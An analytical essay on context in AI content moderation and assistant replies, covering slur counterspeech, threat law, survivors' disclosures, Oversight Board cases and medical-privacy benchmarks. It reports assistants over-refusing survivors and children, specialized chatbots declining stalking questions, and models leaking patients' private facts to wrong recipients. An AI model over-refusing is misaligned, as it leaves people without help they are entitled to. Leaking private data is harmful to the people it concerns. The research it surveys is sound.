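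In the most careful recent test, *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One sentence in each pair uses a slur against a woman, and the other objects to the same slur. They replaced the slur with a placeholder and counted a pair as correct only if a model classified both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers got 93 percent of the sentences right but only 82 percent of the pairs.

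The classifier accepted all 72 objections to abuse, and its only errors were 14 abusive sentences that it missed. Yadav and Bhardwaj describe this as mislabeling one counterspeech pair in five, which could be misread as meaning that the classifier flagged people who object to abuse. On a broader version of the test, however, the best classifier flagged about a third of the objections. A leading language model scored 100 percent, but it had helped to write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an upper bound.

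Their main example also shows how hard the categories are to separate. The sentence labeled as a use is a report that somebody called a woman a slur. A woman might write it to tell a friend what happened at work. The label seems to depend on whether the writer condemns the slur, and the language model marked reports without condemnation as borderline.

Today's leading models can probably handle most of these sentences easily, because the text usually shows the writer's attitude. Reclaimed slurs are harder because the text often doesn't show who is speaking. That may explain why a definition in the prompt helped GPT-4 considerably with counterspeech, while Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the judgment needed for reclaimed slurs. When a report or a question could come from either a critic or a bigot, a model needs information from outside the text.

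### Policies about intent, classifiers that see words

In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue that most platform policies define abuse partly by a person's state of mind, usually the speaker's, while the software that enforces the policies mostly processes words. One of their examples is "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again", which Detoxify flags as a threat.

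Instagram's policy, as of May 2024, fits the argument best. Instagram allowed users to share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness, and asked them to make that intent clear. The other policies fit less well. The rules quoted from Twitter concern "entities" that deliberately promote hatred or violence, so they apply more to organized actors than to single posts. TikTok's definition covers content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so it includes unintended attacks.

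The survey of research is more convincing. Of 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive content, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators and 15 gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation. Only three did both and had annotators identify whom the text targeted. A classifier trained on isolated sentences is unlikely to learn how an earlier message changes the meaning of a later one.

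Wang and colleagues also reviewed 168 papers on detection methods, looking for ten kinds of information beyond the usual text features. The most common was information about the user, which only 16 papers used. The three most thorough systems each used only six of the ten. The survey ends in early 2024, before most moderation research had moved to large language models, which can process a conversation and a policy together.

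The paper also proposes showing annotators and classifiers the conversation, the relationship between the people in it, the author's earlier posts and the platform's norms. A system could look up the relevant policy and past exchanges before judging a message, then explain its verdict to a moderator. Reports from other users could add information, although coordinated groups can abuse them. Using more context also requires reading more of people's private exchanges, and annotators may interpret it differently.

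Another proposal is to ask users why they are posting something. A harasser can lie by choosing "to raise awareness" from the menu, but the question could still make some people reconsider, and the answers create a record. If someone gives that reason 40 times while sending the same insult to the same woman, the record makes it fairly obvious that he is lying.

### What a court can find out

The law has a longer history of judging states of mind. The leading American case on threats is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer, identified as C. W., whom he had never met. Each time she blocked him, he opened a new account. Some messages were ordinary, such as "Good morning sweetheart". Others suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and canceled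 some performances.

Colorado convicted him under an objective test, which asked whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough. Whether a statement is a threat still depends on what it conveys to the recipient, whatever the author intended. But to punish the author, a state must prove that he was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. It doesn't have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone.

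The requirement exists mainly to protect people who haven't made threats. If an honest misunderstanding could lead to prison, many people would avoid saying harmless things that somebody might misread. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that the rule will make some dangerous speakers harder to prosecute. She rejected the stricter standards of purpose and knowledge because they would make prosecution harder still and do little more to protect free expression.

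Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough in a stalking case but would not have extended that standard to every threat. In her separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, she warned that outsiders are more likely to misinterpret the language of religious and cultural minorities, and gave the hypothetical example of a student going to prison for sending violent song lyrics. Moderation software carries a similar risk if its training labels come from people who don't know how a community talks.

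A court can't read minds either. Colorado planned to present only the Facebook messages as evidence, but it had two years of them and knew that C. W. had repeatedly blocked the sender. Someone who opens a new account every time a woman blocks him knows that she doesn't want to hear from him, although this doesn't by itself prove that he knew she would fear violence. Courts can also hear from both people, let lawyers challenge their testimony, and take months to decide.

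An automatic filter usually has one message and a fraction of a second to assess it. It would have no basis for blocking Counterman's "Good morning sweetheart", which was alarming only because of who sent it and what else he had sent. But some of this missing context is left out by design. Platforms generally store records of who has blocked whom, and often can link a new account to an old one. A system that used this information could have stopped Counterman's messages without judging what he was thinking.

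### Whether effects should count for more

Content moderators might reasonably reply that they should focus on harm and leave intentions to the courts. A quoted slur can hurt a reader even when the writer is condemning it. A father who sincerely believes that a vaccine alters DNA can discourage other parents from using it as effectively as a liar can, perhaps more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches prioritize observable outcomes, especially for false information.

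For false claims, this reply is largely right. In their prompt for detecting misinformation, Gligorić and colleagues asked whether a text was inaccurate or left out critical facts, and the author's beliefs made no difference. The father and the liar both use the false claim and can mislead people. The distinction between use and mention still matters, because someone who repeats the claim to debunk it gives readers a reason to reject it.

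The reply is weaker for slurs. Removing a post that quotes a slur to denounce it spares some readers a painful word, but it also removes the objection and may leave the original abuse up. A platform can often reduce the harm instead by asking the writer to mask the slur or by blurring it until a reader chooses to see it. Gligorić and colleagues note that people dispute whether it's acceptable to mention certain slurs at all when a milder form is available.

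Software that judges text by its effects still has to guess about the speaker. A filter that acts before publication has to predict how readers will react, which depends partly on what they think the speaker meant. *xList-Hate* (2026) splits hate speech detection into a checklist, with separate questions about whether the speaker endorses the hateful language and whether a reasonable member of the targeted group would feel attacked. With separate answers, a moderator can blur a painful quotation without treating the person who posted it as a bigot.

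The two questions in *Counterman* suggest a similar distinction between stopping a message and acting against its sender. A platform can stop a message because of what it conveys to the recipient, even if the sender meant no harm. C. W. needed the messages to stop, regardless of what Counterman believed about them. Before the platform permanently bans the sender or reports him to the police, it should have better evidence of what he knew or intended, and a person should have time to examine that evidence.

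## Survivors describing abuse

Survivors of abuse often quote their abusers, and they usually need to describe the abuse to explain what happened to them. Their accounts therefore share much of their wording with threats and abusive fiction, which makes them hard to tell apart with any filter that ignores who is writing.

Suppose a woman writes to a chat assistant: "My uncle started coming into my room when I was twelve. He told me nobody would believe me. I'm 35 now and I still feel guilty. Why?" She is disclosing her own past and asking for help, and the message contains nothing graphic. But offenders also ask assistants to write stories that feature a child, an adult relative and a bedroom.

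Companies arrange their safeguards differently. In a typical design, things could go wrong at any of four steps:

| Step | What a speaker-blind check has to go on | Cost of wrongly stepping in | Cost of wrongly doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check on her message | A child, a relative, a bedroom | Her message disappears, or she gets a warning | An offender's request reaches the assistant |
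| The assistant's reply | The same words, if the model ignores who seems to be writing and why | It refuses, and she may not ask anyone again | It writes sexual material about a child |
| Automatic check on the reply | Kind words that repeat details of the abuse | The answer vanishes while she is reading it | Abusive text reaches the user |
| Action on the account | The number of earlier flags | She loses her account and past conversations, and the company might report her | A persistent offender carries on |

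A filter's errors add up for a survivor who often writes about her abuse. If the filter wrongly flags 3 percent of such messages, and she writes 200 of them over a few months, it will flag about six. Someone who uses the assistant for recipes will probably get no flags. If the company counts flags without anyone reading the messages, her six will look like a pattern of misuse, although in all of them she was describing what happened to her.

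### Warnings and the fear of a ban

Users of OpenAI's community forum describe errors at several of these steps. In *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, a thread from the time of GPT-4, a user says they had been journaling with ChatGPT about the emotional effects of their childhood experiences, alongside professional therapy. They say they avoided explicit details, but the system repeatedly flagged their messages and OpenAI emailed a warning that they could lose their account. The user asked the help desk what they had done wrong and had received no reply after more than a week.

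The user received a second warning after moving on to discuss *Crime and Punishment*, and suspected that a remark about getting away with murder had triggered it. Another forum member suggested also using ChatGPT for shopping lists and meal plans, to reduce the proportion of flagged messages.

The user also mentions having used "creative prompting" to get the model to discuss their personal history, shortly before a warning arrived. People trying to extract forbidden material do the same. A wrongful refusal can therefore make a survivor look more suspicious, because if she rephrases her question until she gets an answer, a monitoring system may count this as evasion.

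Another person on the forum wrote that removal notices kept interrupting their conversations about past sexual violence, and wondered where else they could talk about it. In *Flagged to be in violation of policies*, a user says they got a violation email after trying to summarize a report that documented sexual abuse of children at American Indian boarding schools. The U.S. Department of the Interior had also investigated this abuse. The user was passing on other people's testimony, much as a historian or a lawyer might. One reply advised them to reformat the text and watch for keywords that might trigger the filter.

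These threads show that people run into the problem, but not how often. They contain only the users' side, none reproduces the flagged messages, and people whose messages go through have no reason to post. OpenAI has also replaced its models several times since GPT-4, and its current rules allow personal accounts of harm.

### Measuring wrongful flags

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran a much larger test of wrongful flags by five moderation tools: Perspective API, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Four of their seven datasets contained short online comments, about 544,000 in all. The other three contained some 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers assumed that a summary was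 harmless if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or milder.

They tagged texts related to any of nine groups, such as women, LGBT people or people with disabilities. Their measure, speech suppression, is the false positive rate for texts about a group divided by the rate for the whole dataset. A value of 2 means a tool wrongly flags texts about the group at twice the overall rate. For tools that return scores, they compared median scores instead.

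All five tools treated harmless texts about at least one group worse than average, often by a factor of two or three. Perspective API did best, and its worst factor was 1.58, for comments about LGBT people. All five did badly on texts about non-Christian religions. The reasons for flagging often matched stereotypes. For example, the tools tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm.

The ratio can mislead, because it is highest for tools that rarely make mistakes. On the longer texts, OpenAI's flags had a value of 5.05 for men and Claude's had 2.96. But OpenAI's overall false positive rate was only 3 percent, so it wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the texts about men, whereas Claude flagged about 25 percent. (For the short comments, Claude's published figures can't all be right, since an overall rate of 60 percent and a ratio of 1.97 would mean that it flagged 118 percent of the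 harmless comments about white people.)

The audit doesn't include survivors as a group, and it sorts texts by who they are about, not by who wrote them. Its most relevant finding for survivors is that violence appeared in about 30 of the 50 wrongly flagged or highly scored longer texts sampled for each of OpenAI, Google and Claude. If a plot summary suitable for teenagers can set off a filter because it describes violence, a survivor's account could too. The sample doesn't show how likely this is, because it leaves out violent texts that the tools handled correctly.

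*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) describes how toxicity scores poorly distinguish people who commit racial slights from people who recall suffering them, so moderation often penalizes the people it should protect.

No published test seems to measure how often moderation systems wrongly flag survivors' accounts of sexual violence. The nearest is a study by Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, which had two Llama models list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The models' safety guardrails caused what the researchers call "substantial narrative erasure", so parts of the men's stories dropped out of the analysis. The researchers had told the models that the excerpts came from survivors and that an anthropologist was analyzing them, so a lack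 of information about the speaker can't fully explain the erasure. Both models are old and tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

A useful test would pair survivors' accounts with abusive texts about similar events, as Yadav and Bhardwaj did with sentences about slurs. Without the abusive texts, a filter that let everything through would get a perfect score.

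### Human reviewers also get it wrong

Human reviewers can look at the caption and the account as well as the words, but they also remove posts that condemn sexual violence. The best-documented examples come from the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

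Meta's rule on descriptions of sexual violence explicitly depends on the speaker. Meta removes descriptions of unwanted sexual touching unless the survivor or someone supporting the survivor posted them. Reviewers therefore don't have to verify that the writer is a survivor, which would be difficult, and humiliating for survivors. It's enough that the post supports a survivor, which is often clear from the text.

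The rule for images is stricter. Meta may keep up an image of non-consensual touching if it contains no nudity, the survivor isn't identifiable, and the user shares it to raise awareness without "entertainment or sensational context". This exception came from an earlier Indian case. Agrawal (2022) reports in *'Public interest'* that the Board upheld Meta's decision to restore a video of a sexual assault on a Dalit woman, a member of a community at the bottom of India's caste system, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

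The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) shows how the exception works. In November 2025, an Indian news organization posted a video that a woman had filmed on a bus. In the video, the man beside her tries to grope her, and she confronts him. In the caption, the organization praised her and criticized the bystanders for not helping. A user reported the post for sexual exploitation.

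The video met all three conditions. The caption condemned the harassment, nobody could identify the woman, and there was no nudity. Human reviewers still assessed it three times and reached the wrong answer, as did Meta's policy specialists. Meta removed the post, gave the account a strike and temporarily restricted its features. Meta reversed its decision only after the Board selected the case.

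These reviewers knew who was speaking, so the mistake must have had another cause. The most likely one is the phrase "sensational context", which Meta had not defined for the public or for its own staff. An expert on the region had examined the video and concluded that its context didn't qualify. Ordinary reviewers couldn't apply the exception, because Meta reserves it for posts that they pass on to specialists.

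The same decision covers a video from Brazil of a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes. A journalist had posted it with a warning about women's safety. Meta removed it as a "creepshot", a secretly taken sexual image. Meta's public rule applies to such images only if the user means to mock, sexualize or identify the person. Internally, Meta told reviewers to remove images of public masturbation that mocked, sexualized or identified the man, even if the post condemned him.

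The Board found that the post didn't try to identify him. This is a generous reading, since his profile is visible and the caption gives the bus route and the stop where he got off, so someone on that route might recognize him. He is a data subject too, but the women who take that bus also have an interest in the information.

When Meta restored the two videos, it added warning screens and limited viewing to adults, and the Board approved of both measures. Although the videos were back online, the warning screens automatically stopped Meta's software from recommending them to other users. The Board objected that this defeats the purpose of a post meant to raise awareness.

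A further difficulty arises when someone publishes the details of another person's rape. In the Oversight Board's *Swedish journalist reporting sexual violence against minors*, a user who wanted tougher sentences had described the rapes of two unnamed minors, including one victim's injuries and a perpetrator's boasts. After two years and about two million views, Meta's software flagged the post and a reviewer removed it. Meta also blocked the user from posting anything new for 30 days. On appeal, Meta canceled the strike because the user had meant to raise awareness, but it did not restore the post.

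Meta argued that graphic details can retraumatize victims even when the writer means well, and that it couldn't determine at what point raising awareness causes this harm. The Board distinguished the perpetrator's sexualized language from the user's quotation of it, considered the description of the injuries clinical, and ordered Meta to restore the post.

The Board was probably right about the quotation, but Meta's concern is stronger here than it would be for a survivor's own post, because the girl hadn't chosen to tell two million people about her injuries. Advocacy groups told the Board that reporters should get survivors' informed consent. Some Board members also worried that readers could identify the victims from their ages, the town and the court reference numbers. These members wanted Meta to protect the child's privacy in doubtful cases.

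The Oversight Board selects a handful of cases, so its decisions don't reveal Meta's overall error rate. In the Swedish case, Meta removed five posts from the user's page in 2021 and restored three of them as mistakes. The Board found that a fourth removal was also a mistake. In its later Violence Against Women cases, the Board found Meta's guidance so confusing that moderators could hardly reach the right conclusion.

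A platform could give its software examples instead of rewriting the guidance. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model summarizes each post, keeping suspicious passages word for word and noting the type of expression. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions and decides by a vote among those that are similar enough. If none are similar enough, a person decides. Moderators could add the bus video to such a library as an example of a permitted post. But the system might wrongly flag a survivor's account because the account most closely resembles an abusive post about similar events, and Lu, Li and colleagues didn't test for that.

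### When the assistant's reply does harm

If the woman's message gets past the filter, the assistant still has to answer it. Developers often treat a refusal as the safe choice. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption with 19 American social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. The researchers invented 12 messages based on documented harms to children, such as abuse and bullying, and collected real chatbot replies to them. Each practitioner judged two replies to each of two or three messages.

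The practitioners thought refusals could do harm. One pointed out that a child who has always heard there is nobody to lean on may take a refusal as confirmation and stop asking for help. Another called it irresponsible to leave a child with no follow-up and no connection to anyone else. Adults may feel something similar. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, participants experienced a refusal as a rupture in a relationship that the chatbot's earlier warmth had encouraged.

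But practitioners also criticized replies that were too willing to help. In one exchange, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot supplied them. The child didn't claim to be a victim and may not have thought of herself as one. A model that relies on how speakers describe themselves will miss the warning sign, and so will a filter for violent or sexual words. Practitioners preferred a reply that pointed out the age difference and explained why it was a concern.

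Even when the chatbot recognized abuse, its reply could be poor. One practitioner thought the 14-year-old would never call a "national sexual assault" hotline, because she wouldn't associate her relationship with violence. Another warned that young people may be put off by words like "abuse" even when they are accurate. Advice to talk to a parent is dangerous if the parent is the abuser, and the practitioners disagreed about when to give it. Many wanted the chatbot to ask questions before offering advice, and to direct the child to a trustworthy adult.

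This is good evidence of what experienced professionals worry about. It doesn't establish how often refusals harm children, since no children took part and nobody followed up on what happened after refusals. It also doesn't show how often chatbots refuse, because the researchers chose pairs of replies that differed, for example, in whether the chatbot had refused. The conversations ended after one reply, so the study didn't test how a chatbot that asked a good question would use the answer.

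In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) more systematically measured chatbots' replies to people whose abusers use technology to stalk, monitor or harass them. They extracted 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on Reddit's forum for stalking victims. In September 2025, they put 50 of these to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots designed for survivors of domestic violence, HopeChat and Ruth.

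Of the 250 replies, 49 (19.6 percent) contained damaging guidance, meaning advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence. For example, Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without considering the risk of renewed contact. Resetting a phone is sensible after an ordinary hack, but it can erase evidence and alert a stalker that his victim has found his spyware. One such recommendation was enough for a reply to be labelled damaging, however good the rest of its advice. The comparable figures were 17.3 percent for relevant web pages and 13.3 percent for relevant Reddit threads, though the Reddit figure represents only four of 30 threads.

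The specialized chatbots weren't safer overall. HopeChat declined questions about stalking and harassment that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence. It made fewer unsafe recommendations partly because more than half of its replies contained no substantive technical guidance. Ruth failed to account for risks such as escalation in 44 percent of its replies. In one reply to a question about hidden cameras and trackers, Claude suggested that feeling watched might be a symptom of mental illness before it addressed the question.

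To build their collection, Tabassum and colleagues also had to separate victims from abusers. They excluded 242 questions, about 8 percent of the relevant ones, because the posts showed abusive intent. Two annotators agreed closely on which writers were victims and which were abusers, with a kappa of 0.90, and an automatic classifier scored an F1 of 0.96 on 100 human-labeled posts. So a writer's role can be fairly easy to infer from a full post. But these scores measure agreement with human readers, who would also have been fooled by an abuser convincingly posing as a victim.

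The chatbots received only a short question extracted from each post, so they had less context than the classifier, which may explain some of their failures. But real users often leave out context too, and a chatbot that doesn't know whether an abuser is monitoring someone's phone can ask before suggesting a reset.

### Offenders with a cover story

Companies have good reason to be suspicious of text about child abuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload abusive images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail. Others present their requests as role-play or fiction. OpenAI doesn't mention offenders who pose as survivors, but someone who disguises a request as fiction could as easily disguise it as a survivor's account. If companies exempted every first-person account from checks, offenders would soon use this disguise to avoid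 them.

The law also limits how lenient a company can be. In the United States, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), although federal law doesn't require it to search for such material. OpenAI does search, by comparing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image with the hashes of known abuse images. It also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to look for abuse images that aren't yet in any hash library. For text, OpenAI uses classifiers that take context into account, and its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it.

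OpenAI reports all instances of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, including attempts to request it, and immediately bans the accounts. According to OpenAI's summary for the first half of 2025, these reports may include the material and information about the user and the child, and NCMEC passes them on to the police. A mistaken report is therefore much worse than a deleted message, because a survivor who asked why she feels guilty could become a suspect.

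Hash matching can work largely without information about the speaker, because a known abuse image harms the child in it no matter who uploads it or what explanation they give. Written accounts need different treatment. U.S. law defines child sexual abuse material as images and video, so the woman's message about her uncle doesn't qualify. Whether her message is a problem depends on what she wants from the assistant.

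That suggests the assistant can often protect survivors, without trusting every claim to be one, by judging the requested output instead of the speaker. The woman wants to know why she feels guilty, and a good answer doesn't require any sexual detail. An offender who copied her message word for word would get the same answer, which would be useless to him. If he then asked the assistant to continue the scene, it could refuse without deciding whether he was lying.

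Some survivors need the details, for example to prepare a statement for the police. An assistant could put the facts a survivor supplies in order, in plain language, without adding any or making them erotic. The Oversight Board relied on a similar distinction between clinical and sexualized language in the Swedish case. A filter that checks only for a child and a sexual act would block the statement, so the check on the reply also has to distinguish clinical from sexualized language.

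Testing whether a filter can tell survivors' accounts from abuse material is harder than usual. OpenAI notes that American law forbids companies to test their models with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material, and it supports legislation to protect responsible testing. The restriction doesn't prevent a company from running survivors' non-graphic written accounts through its filters, with their consent, and counting how many are wrongly flagged.

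## Patients sharing their own medical data

Like survivors, patients often have to describe private facts about themselves to get help. With medical facts, though, the harm depends mostly on where the information goes and rarely on the wording. Someone can lose her job if her diagnosis reaches the wrong person, even if it is accurate and politely phrased.

An invented example is "Elena Marsh has Huntington's disease, and her genetic test found 44 CAG repeats." Huntington's is an inherited disease that gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain. The test counts repeats of a short stretch of DNA within one gene. People with 40 or more will almost certainly develop the disease if they live long enough.

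### One line, five flows

In every flow below, the subject is Elena and the information is her diagnosis and test result. The other three parameters of contextual integrity vary.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Terms | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena asks an assistant what her result means | Elena | The assistant and the company that runs it | In confidence, to get an explanation | Yes |
| The assistant explains the result | Assistant | Elena | In answer to her question | Yes |
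| The assistant writes to her neurologist | Assistant | Neurologist | At her request, for treatment | Yes |
| The assistant writes to her employer | Assistant | Employer | She asked only to move a meeting | No |
| Someone she doesn't know asks about her | Assistant | Stranger | She knows nothing about it | No |

Elena's message is proper because she is both sender and subject, and she chose whom to tell and why. The assistant's answer is proper because its recipient is the person it concerns. If her teenage son opened the same conversation on the family laptop and asked about it, the recipient would be him instead of Elena, although the chat would still label his messages "user".

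The messages to the neurologist and the employer have the same sender but differ in recipient and purpose. Even an appropriate recipient isn't enough if Elena hasn't agreed to the message, so if she mentioned her result while asking about something else, the assistant shouldn't write to her neurologist. She may also decide to tell her employer, for example to ask for shorter shifts. Whether that disclosure is proper then depends on the type of information, because the employer needs to know what she can no longer do but doesn't need the number of repeats.

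The stranger has neither a suitable role nor Elena's permission. According to OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, the company trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people. But strangers can give reasons for asking. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) distinguishes whether a situation calls for the information from whether the person asking is entitled to it. For example, a student who is owed a refund has to give the billing office her bank details, but a classmate who asks for them has no right to know.

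They tested the distinction by having language models play both people in a conversation, one holding a private fact and the other trying to get it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the holder, always withheld the fact when the situation didn't call for sharing it and the asker had no relevant role, and always shared it when the need was real and the asker was the right person. It did worse when the need was real but the asker was the wrong person. The facts were social security numbers, bank details and addresses, but the same tactic could work for medical data. A caller who says that Elena is in an emergency room and the staff need her test result may be right about the need but still be the wrong person to receive the result.

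### A social security number in a web address

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a guide to how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which the recipient of information changes without anyone writing a message. A user asks whether she qualifies for the earned income tax credit, which goes to Americans on low incomes, and gives her income of $28,500 and her social security number. The assistant searches the web and finds a page that recommends checking eligibility at a web address with her income and social security number filled in.

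Opening a web page sends its full address to the site's server, which usually records it. The assistant would therefore give the number to an unknown site if it followed the page's advice. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep looking for official sources instead. The approved answer repeats the user's income, because eligibility depends on it, and leaves out her social security number.

Elena would face the same risk if she asked about clinical trials and the assistant found a site that required her diagnosis in the web address. A filter that deleted personal data as users typed it would stop both leaks, but it would also keep the assistant from helping someone fill in a form. Checking what the assistant sends to other sites would stop them too, and users could still talk about themselves.

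### Whom US health privacy law binds

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. It doesn't restrict what patients disclose about themselves, so Elena could publish her own test result. Her neurologist would generally need her written authorization to publish it or send it to her employer, but not to share it with another doctor for her treatment.

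HIPAA usually doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot either, because the company behind it isn't working for Elena's clinic. If the clinic hired the same company to run an assistant for patients, the company would probably count as a contractor, and HIPAA would apply. The company's legal duties could therefore differ even if Elena sent the same sentence to the same model. Some state laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, cover companies that HIPAA doesn't.

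HIPAA is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to refuse to discuss what a user says about her own health. It also does little to protect her from what a chatbot company might later do with the information.

### Withholding what the patient chose to share

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often assistants refuse or redact what users say about their own health. It could happen because tools that detect personal data typically search for types of information, such as names, phone numbers and sometimes medical details, and replace them with placeholders. These tools generally don't check whether users are describing themselves.

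Such a detector would probably remove the name from "I'm Elena Marsh and I have Huntington's disease", although Elena typed it herself. It might leave "I have Huntington's disease" alone because the sentence names nobody, even if her account identifies her. If it also removed her repeat count of 44 as a medical detail, the assistant could no longer explain her result, because the meaning depends on the count, and people with 36 to 39 repeats may never become ill.

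Redaction can make sense when the recipient changes. OpenAI tries to remove personal identifiers from the data it uses for training. Elena loses nothing if her name is removed from that data, though she would if it were removed from a letter to her neurologist.

The nearest measurement is *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models pass on what a patient would need them to. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each. They gave models all the facts about one person as memories from earlier chats, then asked for a message to a particular recipient, such as a doctor or a landlord. Each person had about 46 such tasks, and for each task the researchers labeled facts as necessary or inappropriate to share. For instance, they labeled one man's mild hypertension as necessary for his doctor but inappropriate for his financial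 adviser.

The models included only 44 to 59 percent of the necessary facts on average. When GPT-5 wrote to emergency room staff, it included about 70 percent of the necessary facts about physical health and 23 percent of those about mental health, so a patient who relied on it would have given staff an incomplete history.

Some of the facts counted as omitted may only have been reworded. The model that checked the messages counted a fact as shared only if the message stated it in full, so "my dose went up in February" might not count when the memory gave an exact date. Leaving out details is also milder than refusing to help. But the low scores show that a message can be bad for a patient without leaking anything.

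### Carrying a disclosure somewhere else

Mireshghallah and colleagues had each model write every message five times. They also measured a violation rate, which is the share of a person's facts that the model revealed at least once to somebody who shouldn't have received them.

| Model | Facts revealed at least once to a wrong recipient | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
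| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In one message, a model told a college's financial aid office that the applicant's doctor had increased his blood pressure medication. In another, a loan officer learned that the applicant's weight had fallen from 102 to 85 kilograms.

These rates count a fact as leaked once any message reveals it, so they can only rise with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40 tasks, and reached 25.1 percent when it wrote each message five times. That doesn't mean a quarter of its messages contained a leak. A fact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in each message has about an 18 percent chance of leaking at least once in 200 messages. Counting this way makes sense for privacy, since a patient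 can't make her employer forget a diagnosis. But a user who reads each draft before sending it could catch many of the leaks.

The labels are less reliable. GPT-5 produced them by judging each fact from the viewpoint of people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only labels on which all three agreed. This removed borderline cases, but GPT-5 was still partly scored against its own judgments. On average, the labels covered about 90 of the 147 facts for each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that many labels are missing from the released data and that some memories make little sense without the others.

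When the prompt asked GPT-5 for the bare minimum of information, the model revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also fewer necessary ones. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start revealing private details from memory unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Fu, Qin and colleagues found similar leaks in *CI-Work*, with violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent when AI agents handled simulated workplace tasks.

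All the models in the table are well behind the current ones, which may do better. But assistants do store real health information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked, and 35 percent of the users had health information in memory. That is 28 people, too few for a precise estimate, and the analysis doesn't show how often the information turned up where it shouldn't.

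Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled American adults who used chat assistants or had cut back on them. Participants usually described what they needed without naming their diagnosis. For example, a woman might ask for wheelchair-accessible places to go on a date without explaining why she uses a wheelchair. Participants tended to name their condition when they asked medical questions or expected the assistant to know what the label implied.

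The participants judged the same disclosure differently depending on which recipient they had in mind. Some thought of the assistant, which doesn't judge them, and told it more than they would tell people. Others thought of the company storing the data and told the assistant less. In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues also cite, 60 percent of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 percent of the disabled respondents would prefer it if the tool shared the images with a technology company.

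Memory helps disabled users, who otherwise have to explain the same need in every conversation. But it also makes a detail that someone gave for one question available for every later one, and the detail may come up when she is planning dinner or asking on a friend's behalf. This happened to the interviewer, who is disabled herself, when an assistant inserted a fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

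In theory, a switch for every statement would let users decide where each one goes. Of the eight participants who discussed such switches, four didn't want them. The participants preferred control over which conversations could use a memory, where it came from, how long it lasted and who could see it. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these preferences are, but someone already managing an illness may understandably not want to maintain a list of permissions too.

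### Training a model to share the right things

Developers can add a privacy check that runs while the assistant is working. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports tests in which such a check cut leaks by OpenAI's o3 from 17.4 to 7.3 percent in tasks with two tools, and from 22.6 to 16.4 percent in tasks with three. Developers can also train the model itself. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* by rewarding the model for sharing the right facts.

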